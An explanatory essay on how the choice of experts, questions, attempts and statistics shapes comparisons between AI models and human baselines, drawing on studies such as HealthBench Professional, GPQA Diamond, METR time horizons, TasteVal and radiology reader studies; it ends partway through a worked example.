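OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, addresses the complaint that doctors in such tests work without their usual tools. Physicians with relevant specialties had unlimited time and full internet access, but no AI, when writing answers to clinical questions. According to The Decoder, the physicians scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in the version OpenAI built for clinicians and 48.1 in its basic form. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8.

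These conditions are fairer to the doctors than Microsoft's, and the gap between doctors and AI is much smaller. The two tests differ in too many other ways to say how much of the change comes from the conditions. But HealthBench Professional is good evidence that doctors don't always outperform AI even when they have references and time.

The scores are harder to interpret. OpenAI wrote the test and scored its own models on it. Graders check each answer against a list of items it should cover, which rewards completeness. A language model can cover 15 items in seconds, while a busy specialist may mention only the four that matter. About a third of the examples came from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, which probably lowered the models' scores. The clinicians' version leads by 15 points, and that lead would probably remain after some changes to the scoring, but the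 basic model's lead of 4.4 points might not.

### Doctors with their own patients

Only one of these comparisons tested doctors doing their normal jobs. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) studied Google's AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text chat. One hundred patients with an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic talked to AMIE up to five days beforehand, then saw their scheduled doctor or nurse practitioner. The clinicians were regular clinic staff who agreed to take part. They could examine the patient, consult records and use their ordinary tools, and a senior doctor supervised residents.

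Three evaluators compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians', without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses (p = 0.6) or in the safety of the plans (p = 1.0). The clinicians' plans were more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004). In 90% of cases, AMIE's list of diagnoses included the one in the patient's chart eight weeks later.

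This baseline may overstate how well the clinicians did, which is the opposite of the problem with Microsoft's. Before each appointment, the clinician received a transcript of AMIE's conversation, including its list of possible diagnoses. If the list reminded clinicians of something they would have missed, their scores partly reflect AMIE's work. The final diagnosis also came from a chart written by the clinic's own staff, which may have favored the clinicians' diagnoses. AMIE had a long conversation with each patient but couldn't examine anyone.

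The clinicians' advantage in practicality and cost might shrink if AMIE had more information about the clinic and what its patients could manage. But the clinicians were compared with AMIE under their normal working conditions, so this advantage deserves more weight than a lead on written cases. The study can't show whether AMIE diagnoses as well as clinicians working without its help. The lack of a significant difference among 100 patients doesn't establish that the two are equally good, and most people who visit a primary care clinic have common problems on which neither side could do much better than the other.

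## How do the choice of questions, attempts and human score shift the gap?

Even with well-chosen experts and fair conditions, evaluators must decide which questions to keep, which attempts to count and which human score to compare with the model's. Each decision tends to favor either the humans or the model, and evaluators can usually predict which.

### Questions that experts got right

GPQA is a test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search wouldn't help much. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had a PhD in the right field, or were working toward one, got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, despite averaging more than half an hour per question with full web access. The experts' score rises to 74% after discounting errors they identified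 in retrospect, an adjustment that AI systems don't usually get.

AI companies mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. A question qualified for Diamond if both experts who tested it answered correctly and most of the non-experts didn't. This is a sensible way to remove ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, but it makes those experts' score on Diamond a poor baseline, because their correct answers helped determine which questions were included.

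Under a strict version of the rule, the experts would have scored 100%. GPQA also included some questions that one expert had missed, if that expert then accepted the official answer, so the published figure is about 81%. In September 2024 OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs to compare with its new o1 model. These experts, who had played no part in choosing the questions, scored about 70%. The model scored about 77%, below the original experts and above the new ones.

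Selection alone can produce a drop of this size. Suppose experts have a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on half of a test and a 40% chance on the other half, for an average of 65%. Two experts will both be right on 81% of the easier questions and 16% of the harder ones. If the evaluator keeps only the questions that both got right, about 84% of those will be easier ones, and the two experts will have a perfect score. A third expert of the same ability would get about 82% on them. The rise from 65% to 82% comes from the subset being easier than the full test, and the original experts' other 18 points come from luck.

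Wrong answer keys may also have contributed to the 11-point drop, because experts who happened to agree with a wrong key would have scored better than new experts who knew the right answer. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), expert reviewers disagreed with the question writers about seven of the 198 Diamond questions. Even if OpenAI's experts missed all seven, that would explain only about 3.5 points of the drop. OpenAI gave few details about how its experts worked. They may have had less time, weaker incentives or specialties that matched the questions less closely. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed, but 70% is the better baseline because it comes from people whose answers didn't shape the test.

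Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) filtered questions in a similar way, on a much smaller scale, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The paper introduced METR's time horizons, which measure AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. For the shortest tasks, the researchers wrote 71 questions without looking at how models did, then dropped five because more than one person had failed them.

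### Questions that models got wrong

Benchmark designers often filter questions against AI systems instead, because a test that models already pass can't measure further progress. Kwa and colleagues cite as examples Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and HellaSwag, an older test of common sense. The designers of both removed problems that the best language models of the time could solve.

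Keeping only the questions a model got wrong makes that model look worse relative to people. Suppose a model and a group of experts each get 70% of the draft questions right. The model has a 90% chance on half of them and a 50% chance on the other half, and the questions that are hard for the model aren't especially hard for the experts. If the designer keeps only the questions the model got wrong and retests it on those, it will score about 57%. The experts will still score 70%, which puts them about 13 points ahead.

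An equally good new model that finds different questions hard would also score 70% on the filtered test, so it would seem 13 points better than the old model. Part of the rapid early progress on a filtered benchmark can therefore come from the filter.

Filtering out questions that models answer correctly also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong key, and a model gets 60% of the other 950 right. It will be marked wrong on nearly all of the 50 and on 380 sound questions. If only these questions are kept, the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 12%. Experts who know the right answers will be marked wrong on the miskeyed questions too, so nobody can be expected to score much above 88%.

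Designers can create a mild version of this effect without running a filter. METR (2026) acknowledges in a January note on time horizons that it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two.

Choosing tasks that a program can score has the opposite effect. AI developers can train a model by letting it attempt such tasks repeatedly and rewarding success, so models tend to be unusually good at them. METR makes this point in its note and adds that it is hard to write automatically scored tasks that don't overestimate how well models do in real work. In TasteVal, a test of designing AI experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance. The experts had been able to see their scores, so 0.54 probably understates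 how the model would compare with experts who couldn't.

### How METR turns human work into task lengths

METR's measure depends on the human times attached to its tasks, which it obtains as follows:

1. METR pays several people to attempt a task while it times them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the typical number of attempts at about four per task.
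2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the task counts as 4 hours long. The ordinary average would be 5 hours, and using it throughout would make the human times about 25% longer.
3. If there are no usable human times, a researcher or another expert estimates the length. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's early 2026 set have such estimates.
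4. An AI model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the length of the task. The model's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Anything that lengthens the human times makes the AI system look better, because the same successes then count as successes on longer tasks.

Human completion times are most often estimated, rather than measured, for the long tasks now used to test the best models. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of at least 8 hours had measured human times.

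### What happens to failed attempts?

Kwa and colleagues counted 558 human attempts at METR's longer tasks, of which 286 succeeded. The geometric mean does not directly include the failed attempts.

Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in 2 hours and 8 hours, and the other two give up after 5 hours and 10 hours. METR would call this a 4-hour task. But both people who gave up had worked for longer than that, so the task would probably take a typical member of the group more than 4 hours. Medical researchers use survival analysis for a similar problem, when a study ends before every patient has recovered. Here it would treat the two failures as evidence that the task takes those people more than 5 and more than 10 hours. The simplest version divides the total hours worked by the number of successes, which gives 25/2, or 12.5 hours.

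Counting only successes therefore makes tasks look shorter and AI systems look weaker. Kwa and colleagues agree, and expect the problem to be worst on the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

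METR has reasonable arguments for leaving out failed attempts. Some people lacked the expertise for a task, and others seem to have been interrupted or got bored. METR's pay scheme also gave people a reason to guess quickly or abandon a task early and move on to one that would earn them more. Someone who quits after 20 minutes for that reason tells us almost nothing about how long the task takes. The same problem may affect other tests. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which tested members of the public on unfamiliar puzzle environments, the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes and the median successful one 8.1.

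In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), METR researcher David Rein was open to using experts' failed attempts. He thought that an expert's failure is some evidence that a task is difficult, but that METR would need more attempts per task to use it well. Filan raised a deeper problem. People who know how to solve a certain kind of differential equation may do it as quickly as most people multiply 67 by 34, so timing only those who succeed can make the two tasks look equally hard. Rein replied that METR wants to separate the length of a task from the expertise it requires. Length is useful to measure on its own, but a 2-hour task may then be one that any engineer could finish or one that few could.

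One alternative is to calculate a time horizon for people too, by fitting the same curve to their successes and failures. METR paid people for up to 8 hours per task, so their horizon should be about 8 hours. Kwa and colleagues got about 90 minutes, less than the 110 minutes they reported for OpenAI's o3. They consider the human figure artificially low because many of the failures came from the pay scheme. If so, this method favors AI, since it treats quitting out of boredom or for a better-paid task as a human failure.

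The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how strongly estimates can depend on these human success rates. It estimates the task length beyond which people outperform a model. The figure in the title, more than 800,000 years, is so large because the fitted curves barely cross. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes. The post's estimate of when AI reaches human level moves much less, from early to late 2026.

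### Slow workers and noisy times

The people METR times may also be slower than the experts readers have in mind. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues from this and other evidence that the human times are inflated, which also inflates the models' time horizons. METR recruited its engineers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so most people had little to gain by hurrying.

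Witkin is right that these times don't represent humans in general. But the factor of 5 to 18 comes from a handful of problems, and the maintainers already knew the code extremely well. The models' results also fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A time horizon is therefore a reasonable way to compare AI with a capable newcomer, but it would greatly overstate AI's ability relative to someone who knows the project.

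Chance errors in the timings bias the results in the same direction. METR (2026) estimated in March that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the task's true length. The tasks that appear longest probably include many whose times are too high, for the same reason that top scorers regress toward the mean. Correcting for this might lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

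This reduction would roughly cancel the effect of the missing failures. Raising a time horizon by 28% to 47% and then lowering it by 30% leaves it between 10% lower and 3% higher than it started. This is only a rough estimate, because the two corrections come from separate analyses and the second is very uncertain. Still, the missing failures alone aren't enough to conclude that METR's figures are too low overall.

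The growth trend is more dependable than any single horizon estimate. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that the horizon doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The main risk to the trend is an error that grows with task length. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger engineers, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data.

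Changing the tasks can matter more. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, though the two estimates also used somewhat different sets of models. Nguyen and Fithian found that task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for models than 2-minute tasks, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

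### METR's results in November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measurements with new tasks. Some of these would take people far longer than the earlier tasks, and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some AI capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

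For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

Using only tasks with checkable answers would therefore make AI look better than using only tasks that require judgment. The comparison should include both kinds of task, preferably with separate results.

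### The best of several people

The choice of human score can matter as much as the choice of tasks. If several equally skilled people attempt a task, the best result will be above their average through luck alone. If results follow a bell curve, the best of two people will score, on average, 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three 0.85, and the best of ten 1.54.

This affects TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn released in October 2026. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field. The experts then designed experiments, which an AI coding agent ran with up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

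The AI models used the same coding agent and the same limits. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time a model needed to match the expert bar. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Each model attempted each task six times, and its result was the average. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

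The comparison favors the humans because it compares an average model run with the best of two or more human attempts. Suppose that one standard deviation between experts is a factor of two in efficiency. This is only a guess, but METR's human times vary by about that much. The best of two experts would then be about 1.5 times as efficient as a typical expert, and the best of three about 1.8 times. Opus 5.5's lead over a typical expert would be 3.4 times in the first case and 4.1 times in the second, instead of 2.3. The published interval doesn't correct for this, because it reuses the same winning attempts.

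The bar also combines the best attempts by different people across eight tasks, and an individual would be unlikely to match it on all of them.

Opus 5.5 was the best of 20 models, and using the top scorer favors AI. The effect is probably small, because most of the 20 were older and clearly weaker, so few could have come first by luck. But the interval for the runner-up, Claude Fable 5.1, ran from 0.76 to 3.81, which includes parity with the experts. TasteVal is good evidence that one model exceeded a demanding human baseline on its tasks, but weaker evidence that leading models in general do.

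The model and the experts can also be compared on cost. A run by Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282, and an expert's attempt cost $9,123. For the price of one expert attempt, a developer could run the model 32 times and keep the best result. That would be sensible in practice, but chance alone would make the best of 32 runs better than an average run.

A best-of-several bar is right when the claim is about the best work people can produce, or when a company would commission several attempts and use the best one. The second case requires a reliable way to recognize the best attempt, which TasteVal's automatic scoring provides. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could replace one engineer should use the average expert instead. Either way, the report should state how many people attempted each task, because the best-of-several bar rises with every extra person even if nobody gets any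 better. When the data allow it, the simplest solution is to compare the model's average with the human average, and its best of three with the human best of three.

### One model against a crowd

Combining people's answers also raises the human score, because people make different mistakes and these partly cancel out in a crowd median. The gain doesn't come from selecting a top scorer who got lucky.

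Suppose three forecasters answer the same three questions, and the event happens each time. Each forecaster gives 90% on two of the questions and 30% on the other, but each gives the 30% on a different question. Each forecaster's Brier score is 0.17 (lower is better). The crowd's median forecast is 90% on every question, so its Brier score is 0.01, which is better than any individual forecaster's.

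On a single yes-or-no question, the median can't beat most of the crowd, because it is the middle forecast and about half of the crowd will be closer to the truth. It gets ahead over many questions because the people who beat it keep changing. If all three forecasters had given 30% to the same question, the median would also have been 30%, and combining their forecasts would not have helped.

An AI model exactly as good as each of these three forecasters would also score 0.17, but it would look far worse than them if it were compared with the median. This matters for ForecastBench, where the human score is a median of about eight superforecasters per question.

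Comparing one model run with one person shows whether the model could do the work of a single forecaster, while comparing it with a panel's median forecast shows whether it could replace the whole panel. The second comparison is useful to an organization that already pays for a panel. But a model that does worse than the median forecast might still do better than every person on the panel.

Evaluators can also combine AI forecasts, either from repeated runs of one model or from different models. Repeated runs are likely to help less, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Some leading forecasting systems already combine several models, so comparing them with a human crowd is fairer than comparing a single model run with that crowd.

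### The best of many AI systems

Luck helps the AI side when many systems enter a test and the report focuses on the winner. If each of a number of entrants has the same chance of passing the human bar by luck, then:

chance that at least one passes = 1 − (1 − chance for one)^(number of entrants)

The table assumes that all entrants have the same true ability, that this ability is below the human bar, and that luck affects each entrant's score independently. A standard error is the typical amount by which luck moves an entrant's score.

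| How far the entrants are really below the bar | 1 entrant | 10 entrants | 50 entrants | 100 entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error | 16% | 82% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2 standard errors | 2% | 21% | 68% | 90% |
| 3 standard errors | 0.1% | 1% | 7% | 13% |

On a 200-question test where scores are around 70%, two standard errors are between 6 and 7 percentage points. A system that is worse than the experts by that margin would have only a 2% chance of scoring above them if tested once. If 50 such systems were tested, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one would score above the experts. If the systems were exactly as good as the experts, testing ten would be enough for at least one to almost certainly appear better.

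Real entrants often share an underlying model, so a chance win is less likely than the table suggests. If 27 related models count as 5 to 19 unrelated ones, as in Yang and Chen's scenarios, and each has a true score two standard errors below the bar, the chance that at least one passes is between 11% and 35%, compared with 46% for 27 unrelated models.

Real systems differ in skill, so even with many entrants, the winner is usually among the most capable. But a narrow win by the best of 100 is much weaker evidence than an equally narrow win by a system the evaluator chose in advance.

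The table below lists the side that each choice usually favors.

| Choice | Side it favors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep questions that the experts got right, then report the same experts' scores | Experts | Their lucky answers helped to pick the questions |
| Keep questions that current models got wrong | Experts | The models' unlucky answers helped to pick the questions |
| Keep only tasks that a program can score | AI | Developers can train models on similar tasks |
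| Leave failed human attempts out of task lengths | Experts | Tasks look shorter, so the model's successes count for less |
| Count every failed human attempt as a lack of ability | AI | Some people quit because of boredom or pay |
| Time people who are new to a project | AI | Tasks look longer than they would be for insiders |
| Take the longest human times at face value | AI | Many of them are too long by chance |
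| Compare the best of several people with an average model run | Experts | Only the human score benefits from picking a winner |
| Compare a crowd median with one model run | Experts | Only the human side can cancel out individual mistakes |
| Report the best of many AI systems or runs | AI | The winner is likely to have been lucky |

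## How many experts and questions does a comparison need?

Even without these biases, chance affects a human baseline. The experts' average score depends on which experts took part, which questions they got, and luck, such as a good guess or a careless slip. More data reduces this random error, but adding experts and adding questions reduce different parts of it.

### The error in a human average

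If every expert answers every question, then:

variance of the average = person variance / experts + question variance / questions + remaining variance / (experts × questions)

Person variance reflects how much the experts differ in skill, and question variance reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty. The remaining variance covers everything else, such as one expert happening to know one answer. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical amount by which the average varies by chance.

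Suppose experts average 70%, with standard deviations of 10 points between experts, 25 between questions and 37 for the remaining variation in individual answers. If 5 experts each answer the same 40 questions, the variance of the average is 100/5 + 625/40 + 1,369/200, or about 42.5, so the standard error is 6.5 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 57% to 83%. That is too wide to show whether a model that scores 75% is better than these experts.

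With 30 experts and the same 40 questions, the standard error falls to 4.5 points, and adding more experts can't bring it below 4.0. With 5 experts and 200 questions, it falls to 4.9 points, and adding more questions can't bring it below 4.5.

The experts don't all have to answer the same questions. Five experts who answer 40 questions each produce 200 answers, and so do 40 experts who each answer five different questions. The second design has a standard error of only 3.5 points because it samples more people and more questions, but the evaluator has to recruit many more people and can't tell which of them are best.

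### Giving the model the same questions

If the model and the experts answer the same questions, some of the error in the gap between their scores cancels. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, so it changes the gap less than it changes either score. If they answer different questions, chance differences in the difficulty of both sets add to the error in the gap.

The table continues the example under three assumptions: difficulty also varies by 25 points for the model, question difficulty for the model has a correlation of 0.8 with difficulty for the experts, and the evaluator runs the model enough times to average out the randomness in its answers. The question variance of the gap is then 625 + 625 − 2 × 0.8 × 625 = 250 with shared questions, compared with 1,250 with different ones.

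| Experts | Questions | Standard error of the human average | Standard error of the gap, same questions | Standard error of the gap, different questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| 30 | 40 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| 30 | 200 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

Giving the model and the experts the same questions nearly halves the error in the comparison when there are 30 experts and 40 questions. It helps much less with 5 experts, because it doesn't cancel the differences between experts. The benefit also depends on how strongly a question's difficulty for the model correlates with its difficulty for people, and there is no benefit if the two are uncorrelated.

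An 80% chance of detecting a real gap requires a standard error of about the gap divided by 2.8. In this example, detecting a 10-point gap on shared questions takes about 21 experts with 40 questions, or 10 experts with 200. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 56 experts even with 200 questions. Variances differ between tests, so an evaluator should estimate them from a small pilot before deciding how many experts to hire.

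The model needs several runs per question too, especially if consistency matters, because a single run can't show whether it gives reliably decent answers or alternates between excellent and terrible ones. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) compared a leading language model with human experts on a data analysis task that required writing code. The experts did better on average and varied less.

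### Radiology's method

Radiology researchers have worked on this problem since the early 1990s, because a study of a new scanner has to account for chance in which radiologists and patients it includes. They call their approach multi-reader, multi-case analysis. In an AI evaluation, the experts would be the readers and the questions would be the cases.

The simple variance formula works for average accuracy, but not for the area under the ROC curve, which is calculated by comparing cases with one another. In 1992, Donald Dorfman, Kevin Berbaum and Charles Metz introduced a method that leaves out one case at a time, recalculates each reader's area, and uses the change to give that reader a score on that case. These scores can then be analyzed like ordinary ones. Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette's 1995 method keeps one area per reader and estimates how correlated the readers' errors are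 because they all read the same cases. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, explain that later work unified the two methods, and that the 1992 method is a special case of the 1995 one.

Chakraborty's *Standalone CAD* adapts the 1995 method to compare one AI system with a group of people. The example uses an older cancer detection program and nine radiologists who read the same mammograms:

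1. Score everyone. When they flagged 20% of the healthy cases, the radiologists correctly located 71.0% of the cancers on average and the program 59.2%.
2. Subtract the program's score from each radiologist's. The nine gaps average 11.9 points.
3. Divide the variance of the nine gaps by nine. This gives 3.1, the error from having only nine radiologists.
4. Leave out each case in turn to estimate how far the nine gaps move together when the cases change. This gives 30.7, the error from the choice of cases.
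5. Add the two and take the square root. The standard error is 5.8 points, and the 95% interval for the radiologists' lead runs from 0.4 to 23.3 points.

An ordinary t-test on the nine gaps skips step 4 and gives an interval of 7.8 to 15.9 points. Its p-value is 0.00015, compared with 0.042 for the full method. For the area under the ROC curve, the radiologists' lead is significant with the t-test (p = 0.012) but not with the full method (p = 0.32).

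The cases account for about 90% of the variance in this example, so hiring more radiologists would barely have reduced it. Testing the program and the radiologists on the same mammograms cancelled only about a third of the error from the cases, probably because the two tended to miss different cancers.

Researchers must also decide which population to draw conclusions about. If they treat both readers and cases as samples, the result applies to similar readers and cases, but if they treat the readers as fixed, it applies only to the readers in the study. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about readers in general. If a study has fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed and saying so.

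Hillis and Schartz also show that a small panel can require an impractical number of patients. In their example, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the area under the ROC curve between two types of heart scan. They would need 170 patients with six readers, 213 with five, and more than 2,000 with three. The same readers interpret both types of scan, so much of the difference in their skill cancels out. That doesn't happen when experts are compared with an AI system, so an AI evaluation will often need more of them.

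AI evaluators could adopt the method with few changes. Medical studies regularly use it. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, for example, tested cardiologists with and without AI help. The main obstacle is that several experts have to answer the same questions, which is practical for a multiple-choice test but not for tasks that take each person 30 hours.

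### "No significant difference" doesn't mean equal

A study with few experts and few questions will usually find no significant difference, even when the real difference is large. To show that two sides perform about equally well, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test then checks whether the data rule out a bigger difference in either direction. At the usual 5% level, the result passes if the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90% and not 95% because the test consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each.)

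Metaculus's spring 2026 contest between bots and professional forecasters is a good example. The bot team's average head-to-head score on the 99 shared questions was −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The Pros' lead wasn't significant, but Metaculus warned that the result "should not be confused with a tie". An equivalence test on these figures works as follows:

1. The 95% interval extends 3.62 points either side of the average. Dividing by 1.98, the multiplier for 99 questions, gives a standard error of 1.82.
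2. The multiplier for a 90% interval is 1.66, so that interval extends 3.03 points either side, from −4.28 to 1.78.
3. With a margin of 5 points, the whole interval fits inside, and the teams count as equivalent (p = 0.02).
4. With a margin of 3 points, the lower end falls outside, and the test doesn't show equivalence (p = 0.17).

A score of −5 means that when the Pros gave 50% to something that happened, the bots gave it 47.6%. With a score of −3, the bots would have given it 48.5%. A 5-point margin seems defensible to me because a reader of forecasts would rarely notice the difference between 50% and 47.6%, and because 5 points is only a quarter of the Pros' lead in mid-2025.

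Metaculus didn't set a margin, though. Evaluators should fix the margin in advance, because anyone who chose one after seeing the data could pick 4.3 and be sure of passing.

Showing equivalence within a narrow margin takes many questions. If the two teams were exactly equal and scores varied as much as they did in spring, we would need about 113 questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, 314 within 3 points, and 2,800 within 1 point.

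Two groups can be equivalent on one measure but not on another. The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, which would be unlikely if each side had an even chance of winning each one. The averages were close because the bots won many of their questions by larger margins.

Medical researchers often use a one-sided version called a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the new system isn't worse by more than the margin. One study compared an AI system with 101 radiologists on 2,652 mammogram exams (Radboudumc, 2019). The AI's area under the ROC curve was 0.840, and the radiologists' average was 0.814. The interval for the difference ran from −0.003 to 0.055. Its lower end is well above −0.05, so the AI passed with a margin of 0.05.

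A non-inferiority test can also support a claim of superiority. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025), by Alves, Schuurmans and colleagues, compared AI with radiologists on the same CT scans in the PANORAMA study. OncoDaily's *PANORAMA Study* reports that the AI scored 0.92 against 0.88 for the 68 radiologists, and was both non-inferior and significantly better (p = 0.001).

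How much a non-inferiority result means depends on the margin. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography system with a 5% margin. The system correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the first human reader, so it counted as non-inferior. But the reader wrongly flagged only 4.8% of these women, so a system that flagged nearly twice as many could still have fallen within the margin. The actual increase was much smaller, and the system found considerably more cancers.

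### Treating the human score as a fixed number

Many charts of AI progress show the human score as a horizontal line, with error bars only on the models. This can make an uncertain result look like a win for the model. Suppose the five experts in the example average 70% on 200 questions, and a model scores 80% on the same questions in one run. If the evaluator treats 70% as exact, the interval for the model's lead is about 4.5 to 15.5 points. Accounting for the choice of experts, and for the difficulty of estimating the spread in skill from only five people, widens the interval to roughly −3 to 23 points, so the model is still probably ahead, but a tie can't be ruled out.

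*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) measured this effect in a real evaluation. The researchers adapted a detective board game into a 37-question test and gave it to five computer science undergraduates and a range of AI models. They then estimated where two models would rank among people, and recalculated the 95% intervals with different sources of chance included.

| Sources of chance included | GPT-4.1's percentile (estimate: 53rd) | GPT-5's percentile (estimate: 98th) |
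|---|---|---|
| Model runs | 45 to 61 | 96 to 98 |
| Questions | 34 to 71 | 90 to 100 |
| People | 1 to 82 | 93 to 100 |
| All three | 0 to 91 | 86 to 100 |

GPT-4.1 looks roughly average if the five students are treated as fixed, but it could rank almost anywhere once the analysis accounts for the choice of students. GPT-5 remains well above average either way, so a small human sample can be enough when the gap is large. Even the widest intervals are probably too narrow, because resampling five people can't produce anyone better than the best of them, and the 37 questions came from only 11 cases.

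Nobody seems to have counted how many AI evaluations treat the human score as fixed. The *HumanVQA* audit recorded 14 details about each report, including the number of participants, but not whether the human score had an uncertainty interval. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard and found that the reports included many recommended details inconsistently and omitted a few entirely.

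Evaluations from 2026 suggest that the practice is common, though more harmful in some than in others. Metaculus's interval treats both teams as fixed. The same ten Pros each answered at least 96 of the 99 questions, so the interval doesn't account for how much the result would change with ten other Pros.

The interval for TasteVal, the test of experiment design, also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of experts, since Jaffe and Sherburn resampled only the tasks and the model runs. This matters less than it seems to because different experts appear to have attempted each task. An unusually strong expert therefore makes the result on that task unusual, and resampling the tasks captures much of that variation. Resampling the tasks wouldn't capture it if the same few people had attempted all eight.

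*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 413 business problems written by 47 experts. In its main table, the experts succeed 92.4% of the time and the best model, Claude Fable 5, 56.9%. The human figure is based on only 33 of the questions and is reported without a confidence interval. Chance variation across those questions alone would give an interval of roughly 78% to 98%, so the small sample can't explain the experts' lead. A bigger concern is that the people who wrote the human answers had also written the questions and the grading checklists, an advantage that adding more questions wouldn't remove.

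## How can a baseline be checked and kept current?

Hiring more experts and writing more questions can make a baseline more precise, but neither corrects for choosing the wrong experts or having them work in conditions that lower their performance. Evaluators can catch these errors if they plan a few checks before the study starts.

### Six steps and the errors they catch

1. State the target population in words that a recruiter could use. "Engineers who have spent at least three years training large models" will do, while "experts" won't. This prevents a claim about one group from resting on another group's scores.
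2. Screen candidates on one set of tasks, much as Cooke does with seed questions. This catches people with good CVs who can't do the work.
3. Score those who pass on a different set of tasks. This removes the inflation that selection causes.
4. Retest a random few of them some months later. A large change warns that their skill, effort or working conditions aren't stable.
5. Match the time limit, tools and incentives in every round to the claim. Otherwise the scores may partly reflect hurry, missing tools or boredom.
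6. Publish each person's score on each task, without names. Readers can then work out the median or the best of three for themselves, and spot anyone who barely tried.

Test conditions alone can determine whether an AI model beats people. In *HumanVQA*, people with no special expertise answered questions about images. They got 67% right when they saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question. When they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked, they got 81% right. Thirteen of 20 AI models beat the people in the first condition, but only six did in the second.

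Unfamiliar software can also hold experts back. In TasteVal, an automated monitor rejected the experts' descriptions of experiments if they were too vague. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last 10 hours of computing time than in the first 10, so the experts were still learning to use the system while being scored. Rejections used up no computing time, so this probably disadvantaged the experts only slightly, but a practice session would have been a sensible precaution.

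### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to compare a model with skilled engineers at diagnosing failed AI training runs. It finds 40 candidates with at least three years' experience, and each spends about 4 hours on 12 short screening tasks. The best 12 have a two-hour practice session and then attempt 30 tasks of about 40 minutes each, which the company draws at random from a pool of 45. Three months later, six of the 12 return to do the 15 tasks they haven't seen. The model attempts all 45.

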